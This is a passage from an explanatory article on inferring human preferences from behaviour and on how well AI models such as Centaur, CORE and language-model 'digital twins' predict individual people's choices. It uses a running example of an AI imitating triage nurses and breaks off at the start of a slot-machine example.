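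Watching her more closely doesn't settle what she wants unless the observer also assumes something about how people err. If she crosses the room to fetch tea when there is coffee next to her, she presumably wants tea. But she could also be acting out of habit, or be a coffee lover who keeps making mistakes and has made another. To rule these out, the observer has to assume something like "people don't go to trouble for things they don't want". That assumption is sensible, but it didn't come from watching her.

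A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If she is the coffee lover, a system that always pours tea loses 2 per cup compared with pouring coffee. Tossing a coin loses 1 per cup on average whichever drink she wants, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues. Any system without information about what someone wants will, for some possible wants, lose at least half the worst possible loss.

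### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and the theory that someone loves coffee but orders the wrong drink nine times in ten seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, would identify the right explanation. They measured an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

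Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour also describes that behaviour, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces what she does. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann found three empty explanations that come close to this minimum, because each adds almost nothing to the behaviour itself. In the first, the person wants nothing and her planner simply outputs what she does. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and her planner carries this out perfectly. The third reverses the reward function and planner of the second, so she dislikes everything she does and always picks what she dislikes most.

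A realistic explanation has to contain more. For example, in an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to state how large it is, for which goods and for which people. We can't work out those numbers from behaviour alone, because someone first has to decide what an unbiased price would have been. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support their conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the empty ones, but a short theory of human error may still be found.

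This reply doesn't answer their other argument. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can be changed so that everything the person wants is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The behaviour stays the same, and the program needs only a few more instructions. So even if researchers found a short, true theory of what people want, a theory that people want the exact opposite would be about equally short.

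Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and he thinks the problem of finding a reasonable approximation of what that person wants would still be far from solved. Machine-learning researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes. To do better than she does, a system needs a model of her mistakes, and Christiano doubts that writing one would be any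 easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks inferring people's preferences can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

The best reply to both arguments is that people infer each other's wants every day. Someone who sees a friend miss a train doesn't conclude that she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann, who raise this point themselves, answer that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about what others want must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

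In the clinic, one such assumption would be that nurses want their patients to survive. Hardly anyone would dispute it, and it rules out the interpretations that a nurse wants the opposite of everything she seems to want or that she acts only from habit. But it doesn't settle whether the easy last call was a lapse. The developer needs more specific assumptions for that, and people agree on those less often. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle in choosing between risks. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

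Asking the nurse which of two conflicting answers she stands by doesn't avoid the problem, because her reply is more behaviour, and under a perverse theory it could be one more mistake. A developer who trusts her reply is assuming that what she endorses when she has time to think is closer to what she wants than what she did in a hurry. That is probably the right assumption for a triage nurse, but no test on the record could have shown it to be wrong, so the developer should write it down where the clinic can see it and object.

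### Modelling ignorance and temptation

Boltzmann rationality assumes that people err at random, and more often when the options are close in value. This assumption fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats errors as random will assign her a preference for smoking. It may also predict her next cigarette very well, so a high score on held-out choices doesn't show that it has identified what she values.

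Evans and colleagues modelled two kinds of systematic error. A person may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. She may also be inconsistent over time, which they represented with hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version, a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. If she is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the $110 is worth only $55 to her now, so she takes the $100. If the same choice is 30 days away, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

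They then built a small town on a grid, with doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. One walker sets off towards the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This makes sense if she prefers the café on the whole but failed to foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for noodles without knowing it was closed. Their method considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and gives each a probability according to how well it accounts for the walk, rather than settling on one.

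In the most informative case, a walker ends up at the doughnut shop twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. Under a model that leaves out temptation, these choices imply that she prefers doughnuts and that the café visit is noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which includes temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. They asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The walker was invented, so neither the model's answer nor the people's can be checked against real preferences.

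Evans and colleagues could therefore show only that their method reaches conclusions similar to people's. Their other experiments support this better. When 120 people learned that the walkers knew the town and had gone to the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. If human judgment supplies the missing assumptions, agreement with people is the right thing to test, though it can't show that they are correct.

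This approach also depends on knowing which errors to include. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of known biases may omit important ones. They favour a more general theory called resource rationality, on which people make good use of limited time and attention, so their errors follow from the shortcuts they take. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues apply a related idea by modelling people as planning part of the way, acting and then planning again. This lets an observer infer a goal even from actions that fail to achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that theories of this kind can explain biases in general. They think that treating each bias as a good use of limited thought in the environment where humans evolved would be extremely hard in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly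 the same as evolution's.

### Modelling what people compare

A developer can also misjudge what question people thought they were answering. To train a robot or a game-playing program, developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually assume that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In their example, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

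Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. For a clip with no chance events, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{total reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where $V^*$ is the best total reward still obtainable from a position. Suppose each move costs a delivery van 1, and the van is four moves from its destination. Leaving aside any reward for arriving, $V^*$ is −4. If the van moves two squares closer, the clip has a total of −2 and the rest of the journey costs 2, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. If it moves two squares away, the total is again −2, but the rest of the journey now costs 6, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. A model based on total reward gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives the first clip 98%.

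The assumption also affects what a developer can learn from the answers. Suppose every move added 1 to the van's reward instead of subtracting 1. The totals of two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, so people who judge by total reward would give the same answers. But a van trained on the new rewards would never arrive, because it would collect more reward by driving around. Knox and colleagues proved that even unlimited answers can leave this kind of ambiguity if people judge by total reward, whereas unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

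Knox and colleagues tested whether people actually judge by regret, using 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited online. They had taught these people a delivery game with rewards in dollars, so unlike Evans and colleagues, they knew the true reward function. The regret model predicted the answers with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.57, against 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to the answer a person gave was therefore about 0.57 under the regret model and 0.54 under the total reward model, a small improvement.

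When Knox and colleagues trained delivery vans on the answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model if the set of comparisons was small. With large sets, both models always did. The regret model's main advantage is therefore that it needs less data, at least in a game this simple. It assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues had excluded people who misunderstood the game, and the assumption is less likely to hold where the judges know less about the task.

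The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high total reward, but it also has high regret because it was a bad decision. A senior nurse reviewing last week's calls could judge them by whether the patient recovered or by whether the triage nurse's decision was sensible given what the nurse knew. If the form doesn't specify which standard to use, some reviewers will use one and some the other, and a model trained on their answers will mix the two.

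### Modelling rules of thumb

Cousins and colleagues instead tried to model the steps people take to reach a decision. In interviews about kidney allocation, some people had said that they cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and picked the patient with more. The model therefore works in two stages. It first learns a rule for each feature, which may ignore the feature, apply a threshold or give less weight to each further unit. It then combines the results with a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. One feature can also change how another counts.

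A separate model was fitted to each of 55 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. In one participant's model, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one. Years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents, and past crimes hardly mattered. A logistic model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, also gave crimes little weight, but it did not capture the large difference between no dependents and one, or the link between dependents and years of life. It still predicted 76% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 78% for the other model.

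Averaged over everyone, the difference was smaller still. The two-stage model matched the logistic model at 90% in the first study and beat it 90% to 89% in the second. These people sometimes changed their answers, so there may have been little room for any model to improve.

The best evidence that the method finds people's real rules comes from five simulated decision-makers whose rules Cousins and colleagues wrote. One gave a point for more years of life gained, a point for having dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, with some random noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. It predicted 89% of choices correctly on average across the five, against 85% for the logistic model. But Cousins and colleagues had built the decision-makers from the kinds of rule that the two-stage model can represent, so the test favoured it. With real people, nobody knows the true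 rules, and when two models predict almost equally well, there is little reason to believe one over the other.

Their model also has the problem of the red and blue buses, because they fitted it to pairs of options and assume Luce's axiom to extend it to larger sets.

Knowing a person's rules doesn't show which of them are mistakes. The participant who ignored years of life for patients with dependents may believe that parents should come first, or may have been saving effort. An imitator would follow the rule in either case. The two-stage model is useful for preference inference because a developer can read the rule, show it to the participant and ask whether they stand by it. A developer couldn't do this with the weights of a large neural network. The developer still has to assume that the participant's answer deserves more trust than their choices.

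### Shared assumptions can be wrong

Large language models learn from human writing, so they might seem a convenient source of the assumptions that people share about each other. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested five models for these assumptions in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between pairs of gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. In the paper's sense, a rational chooser takes the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Many people would take $5 for certain over a 50% chance of $12, although the gamble has an expected value of $6.

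When Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict which gamble a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Part of this gap comes from the format, because the model gave all-or-nothing predictions, as the rule does, while the human figures were proportions. But the pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the model for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o followed the rule much less closely, but it also predicted people's choices less accurately.

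They then tested the reverse task, inferring what someone wants from what they chose. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people had ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87. In the sweets version, people's rankings almost exactly matched those of a model that assumes choosers are rational.

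GPT-4o therefore shared people's assumptions about each other, but those assumptions don't describe how people choose between gambles. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. But the finding about people's assumptions doesn't depend on the model, and it weakens the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Agreement between observers shows that they share a theory of error, but that theory may be wrong. A developer who uses a language model to judge which of the nurse's calls were mistakes may find that human reviewers agree with it, yet still learn little about what the nurse wanted.

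People don't always assume that others are rational. Participants in Evans and colleagues' experiments readily suggested temptation as an explanation when the walker's route passed a doughnut shop. The choices between sweets included no such clue. Observers may allow for an error only when they can see what might have caused it, and choice records often omit that information.

### Whether preferences are the right target

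All of these methods assume that there is a preference behind the choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that often there isn't one that a single score could represent, because people may have no way of trading off some of their values against each other. Suppose a nurse has to choose between sparing a child an hour of fear and sparing an old man an hour of pain. Any model that gives each patient one score implies that some amount of fear is exactly as bad as that hour of pain. If she has never settled on such an amount, the fitted number comes from the model's formula and from which choices happened to be recorded.

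A developer can sometimes tell whether someone is unable to compare two options or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent will choose whichever option improves slightly. If calling the old man would now spare him an extra five minutes of pain, an indifferent nurse will call him, but a nurse who can't compare the two options will probably be as torn as before.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that theories of rational choice don't determine which preferences are acceptable. A nurse who always put patients she disliked last could satisfy every axiom in this section. Preference inference would identify her aim correctly, and the resulting system would pursue it. This is partly why they want an AI system to follow standards that suit its role. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

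The best answer to these objections is that they are weaker when the model has a narrow job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off. Triage comes close to this, because some patient has to be seen next, and nurses make these trade-offs all day whether or not they have a theory of how to make them.

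A system that followed the norms of triage would also need to learn what they require in cases the guidelines don't cover. The evidence would be people's judgments about who ought to go next, which also contain lapses and blind spots, so the developer would still need a theory of how people err. Asking who ought to go next does help with some errors. A nurse who says whom the department ought to call has less reason to think about the physician's dinner than one who is making the call with the physician standing beside her.

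This answer doesn't extend to a general-purpose assistant. Its user may want to save money in one conversation, be generous in the next, and want something different again next year. No professional standard covers everything the user might ask for. A developer who knew which of the user's past choices were mistakes would still have to decide which of the remaining ones the assistant should act on.

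## Measuring how well the model predicts people

The first thing to check is how well the model predicts people's choices, whether the developer wants the system to imitate people or to pursue what they want. In the usual test, the model sees a person's real past choices and predicts only the next one. After each guess, the tester adds the person's actual choice to the history, so later predictions aren't based on the model's mistakes.

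A good score means more when less of the test was in the model's training data. The table lists five versions of the test, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is new to the model | Example in the clinic | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Later decisions by people in the training data | The same nurses' calls in the following month | A good score shows that the model has learned these nurses' habits |
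| Other people | Calls by a nurse who joined later | A good score shows that nurses are alike, or that the model picks up a nurse's habits from her first calls |
| Another task | Deciding who gets the next free bed | A good score shows that some of what the model learned holds for other decisions |
| Altered instructions | The same calls, with the department's rules deleted from the model's input | A drop in the score shows that the model was using the rules |
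| What sets one person apart | Cases on which this nurse disagrees with her colleagues | A good score shows that the model has learned about her as well as about nurses in general |

Researchers gave the personal models of kidney allocation described earlier only the easiest test, because they trained and tested each model on answers from the same person.

### New people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They collected records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They turned each person's session into a text transcript containing the instructions, what the participant saw and each response. In one common kind of experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees the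 reward from each choice.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training normally adjusts. They left these unchanged and added a small set of new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to minimize the usual negative log-likelihood, but only on people's responses, so that the model was not trained to predict the wording of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

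Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a collection of models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The typical probability Centaur assigned to a participant's actual response was therefore about 0.64, against 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one.

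This comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. The researchers fitted each specialised model with a single set of parameters for all participants, so it couldn't adjust to someone who was unusually cautious. Centaur could, because its input included that person's earlier choices in the same session. The participants weren't in its training data, but by the middle of a session it had plenty of information about each of them.

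### New tasks

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments it had not trained on. The smallest change was to the story. In one training task, participants pick spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. The new experiment kept that structure but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment made a larger change, to the structure, by offering three slot machines instead of two.

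Raw scores on these two tasks aren't comparable, because their chance levels differ. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* uses a measure that adjusts for the number of options $k$:

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}}{\ln k}$$

Here NLL is the average negative log-likelihood. A model that guesses blindly gets 0%. A model could reach 100% only by being certain of every choice and always right, which people's inconsistency rules out. Applied to Centaur's results, the formula gives these shares, with the raw scores in brackets:

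| New task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets, two options | 26% (0.51) | 9% (0.63) | 12% (0.61) |
| Slot machines, three options | 62% (0.42) | 44% (0.62) | 11% (0.98) |

The extra training clearly helped on both tasks. The specialised model was a weak baseline on the second, because the researchers had fitted its parameters to the version with two machines. Llama is the fairer comparison there, and it captured 44% without any training on human choices.

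The test using questions from the Law School Admission Test was the hardest, because the training data contained no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Questions on that test normally have five options, and guessing among five scores 1.61. If every response in the experiment was a choice among five, Centaur did slightly worse than guessing, and it beat Llama only because it was less confident in its wrong predictions.

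In six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, Centaur again predicted people better than Llama, though in one the difference could have been due to chance. Together, the results are good evidence that some of what Centaur learned carries over to new experiments. However, the new experiments were still transcripts of psychology studies, and a real choice in a waiting room differs from a slot-machine task in much more than the cover story.

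### Altered instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur had learned how people do these tasks or had only picked up patterns in the transcripts. They altered its input in three ways on four tasks where it had predicted people best. One version left out the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Another kept only the participant's key presses. The third replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

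Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the tasks would do no better than chance without the relevant text, and would produce only Js when told to. Centaur did neither. With the instructions missing or misleading, it still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat Llama on two of them, even though Llama had the original text. Given only the key presses, Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding mention an earlier study by Xie and Zhu, which found that Centaur kept a large lead over such models when its instructions lacked the crucial information.

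According to one paper, Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. These cues can improve predictions a lot, even without any information about what the keys do. If a participant presses the same key as last time in 80% of trials, a model that uses only this fact has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two keys (lower is better).

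The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants never received that instruction and the transcripts showed them pressing other keys. A model that predicts their next key press should disregard an instruction they are plainly not following. Removing the instructions also leaves many clues about the task, because the trial descriptions include feedback. In a task about planting trees, the text includes the number of points a participant would have earned by accepting a tree she rejected.

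The result with only the key presses is harder to dismiss, because the input then contains only the order of the participant's responses. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was also using the rest of the transcript.

An analysis by Binz and colleagues also suggests that the history matters a great deal. In two experiments, Centaur's predictions were better than the consistency ceiling they had estimated. This was possible because their estimate ignored a participant's other choices in the session, which were part of Centaur's input. When they made Centaur predict each response separately, it only matched the specialised models and got about halfway to the ceiling.

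People have habits, so using them to predict someone's next choice is legitimate. But once the model takes over, the history it relies on will consist of its own choices. A clinic can check for this reliance beforehand by running Liu and Ding's test on its own model. It would delete every detail about the patients, leave only the sequence of past choices, and see how far the score falls. If the score hardly changes, the model makes little use of information about the patients.

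### A much smaller model

A small model can predict these experiments well. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents one called CORE, which has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Llama. CORE trained only on transcripts of experiments, whereas Centaur started with what Llama had learned from text written by people.

CORE processes a transcript one speech sound at a time. At each step it retrieves from memory what usually goes with the current input and stores only the difference between that and what actually came, so familiar material adds little. Old entries fade over time. The strength of a new entry and the rate of forgetting depend on the context. CORE has six such layers, each working on the output of the one below, and the last gives a probability for each button.

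Binz and Schulz trained CORE on part of Psych-201, the successor to Centaur's training data. The full collection contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Binz and Schulz kept 137 experiments from 62 studies in which people responded by pressing buttons, and held out up to a tenth of the sessions in each study. The average negative log-likelihood on the 597,873 choices in those held-out sessions works out at 0.44 for CORE and 0.65 for Centaur. They also trained a transformer (the standard design for language models) of similar dimensions on the same data, and it scored 0.55. CORE predicted better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies and better than the transformer in all 62.

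CORE and Centaur weren't compared on equal terms. CORE had trained on other sessions from the same 62 studies, and Binz and Schulz don't report retraining Centaur on them, so some of the experiments were probably new to Centaur. The researchers had also rewritten the transcripts in a different format from the one Centaur had trained on.

One check in the CORE paper suggests how much CORE's familiarity with the experiments helped. It used a version of CORE with one layer instead of six, which can't learn during a session how a participant's choices relate to their results. This version should predict people poorly in learning experiments, yet its score works out at 0.60, which still beats Centaur's. CORE's lead therefore shows that a small model can predict new sessions of familiar experiments very well, but not which model would do better on an experiment new to both.

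CORE also lacks knowledge that people bring to the laboratory. When Binz and Schulz let it make all the choices in simulated experiments, it reproduced all 11 of the published effects they tested on exploration, but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgment. They think this is because many of those tasks depend on knowledge of language and the world. Triage also depends on knowledge that a record of past calls doesn't contain, such as why chest pain is alarming.

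### One named person

A model can predict people fairly well without any information about the person it is supposed to replace. If 60% of people give the same answer to a survey question, a model that predicts this answer for everyone will be right 60% of the time.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a long interview helps a model predict people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a script about their lives and views and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games.

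In the current version of the study, the researchers put each person's information into a prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person. They tested it on 150 survey questions, after removing any that closely resembled an interview question. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
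| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview closed half the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the person's consistency in their own answers, and using the interview and survey together closed two thirds of it.

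Earlier versions reported the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. One earlier abstract, reposted as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gives 83% for interviews and 74% for demographics. The current figures, divided the same way, come to 87% and 76%. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, which makes these results less impressive. The division also makes the model look closer to the consistency ceiling than it is, because that ceiling is higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

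Some of the gain from interviews came from the model finding answers in the transcript rather than predicting them. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview contains the answer to about one in ten of the test questions and gives some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An interview much shorter than two hours would have been enough for most of the gain. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

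The interviews didn't help predict choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey together. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated players tended to choose what would earn the most money, much as GPT-4o had overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles. This matters more than the survey result for anyone who wants a model to choose on people's behalf, because participants had money at stake only in the games.

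Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the test questions. It reached 75.2% on the survey. On the games, its error fell to 0.24, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on about 1.1 million answers and choices from personality tests, attitude surveys, blogs and social media posts. It also learned to score people on psychological traits to inform its predictions. Across 29 kinds of data, four of which it had not been trained to predict, its average accuracy for individuals was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. The questions have different numbers of options, so 50% may be good on some and poor on others, and the average can't be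 compared with Park and colleagues' 72.8%.

Three researchers from the interview study, including Park, later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. Other researchers can apply to use the survey answers and the simulated answers, but not the interviews.

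### The Columbia twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They use "digital twin" to mean a language model that answers as a particular person after receiving detailed information about them. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. They registered 164 outcomes in advance across the studies, ranging from willingness to share a news article to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as the people they represented.

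They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the two answers}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the distance is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The correlation calculated for each question measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

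| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using 500 answers about a person did not measurably improve accuracy over using a short demographic profile, since the difference of 0.002 was well within chance. The extra answers did improve the correlations, but a correlation of 0.197 is weak. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The publisher's news release, posted on Scimex as *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the twins as more like generic personas than like the people they represent.

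Conventional machine-learning models didn't do much better than the twins. Peng and colleagues trained one for each question on some participants' answers, which the twins didn't have. These models needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 their correlation stayed below 0.29. The personal information in this data set may therefore be of little use for predicting how people will answer such questions, whichever model uses it.

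### Why the two studies look so far apart

Peng and colleagues' result seemed disappointing partly because they compared their twins with a model that had only demographics. Before the Columbia study, several of the same researchers had tested twins of the same panel on questions held out from the original survey, without that comparison. Those twins' accuracy was 72%, or 88% of the participants' own consistency, which seemed encouraging, although Peng and colleagues' twins later scored slightly higher, at 0.748.

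The two studies also scored answers differently. Park and colleagues gave no credit for a near miss on the survey, so random guessing scored 35%. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit, which raised the score for random answers to 0.629 and left a good model much less room to improve on guessing. If people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale, a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75.

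Their correlations also measure different things. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated a correlation across questions for each participant, whereas they calculated one across participants for each question. Suppose Ann rates three statements 7, 4 and 2, Bob rates them 6, 4 and 1, and a model predicts 6, 4 and 2 for both. Across the three statements, the model's correlation is about 0.99 with each person, because it has learned which statements people tend to like. Across people, its predictions for Ann and Bob are the same on every statement, so Peng and colleagues would count its correlation as zero.

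In the interview study, a model given only people's demographics predicted personality scores that had a correlation of 0.73 with the scores people gave themselves, but its average error was no smaller than if it had given everyone the average score for each trait. This is probably because a model can get a high correlation of this kind by learning that most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic.

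The studies also asked different questions. A long conversation about someone's life, family, work and politics covers many of the same topics as the General Social Survey. Answers to a personality test are less closely related to whether someone would apply for a particular job or how creative they would find an idea. The studies agree more where they asked about similar things. Both found that language models choose more rationally than people do, and that demographics added little to what a model could predict without any personal information.

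Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own data. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations given only the person's demographics matched the generic one on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. Peng and colleagues had also found that simulations were closer to the generic one than to the person. When Park and colleagues' simulations were given the interview and survey, they matched the generic one on 64% of answers and the real person on 73%.

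Scoring alone is unlikely to fully explain why rich information raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over demographics in the interview study and by almost nothing in the Columbia study. Park and colleagues used a much newer model, which may have helped. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5, and found none that did better overall than GPT-4.1. The simplest explanation is that Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys contained more information relevant to the test questions. A clinic that wants to predict a nurse's triage decisions should therefore ask her about triage, because a detailed personality profile may be of little use.

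### Reading an accuracy claim

If a company offers a clinic a model that predicts nurses' decisions with 80% accuracy, the clinic should ask for four more figures before deciding whether 80% is good.

- The baseline is what the best simple rule would score. If the nurses call the patient who has waited longest 76% of the time, the model adds only four points to a rule that costs nothing. Relative improvements need the same care. Ye and colleagues report a gain of up to 28.4% over general-purpose models, which is about 11 percentage points.
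- The consistency ceiling is about 89% if a nurse gives the same answer to a repeated case 80% of the time. The model has then covered 4 of the 13 points between the simple rule and the ceiling.
- The claim may be about individual decisions or about averages. A model that only has to forecast how many level-3 patients the nurses will call today can make errors in both directions that cancel out. They don't cancel for a patient who waits longer because of one of them. Even averages can be poor. By Peng and colleagues' estimate, the average answer of all their twins was about as close to the human average as the answers of ten people would have been. The clinic should also ask for separate results for each nurse, because a good average can hide one whom the model predicts badly.
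- The spread of the model's answers should match the spread of people's. In the interview study, the answers based on demographics varied only 70% as much as the participants' own, and adding the interview and survey raised this to 87%. In the clinic, the check is to count how often the model ranks each kind of patient first and compare that with the nurses' calls. A model can raise its accuracy by always predicting the usual call, even if this removes every case in which a nurse had a good reason to make a different one.

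## Letting the model choose on its own

In the tests described so far, the model was given a history of a person's real choices. In an independent run, the model makes each new choice from a history of its own earlier choices and their results. Papers also call this a generative, open-loop or closed-loop test. The clinic's imitator would work this way overnight, when no nurse is there to manage the queue. A model can do very well in a prediction test and still choose badly in an independent run.

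### A model that only repeats itself

Suppose a person chooses 100 times between two slot machines. One pays out on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and these rates swap after the 50th play. The person starts on the better machine, notices the losses after the swap and switches machines after the 55th play.

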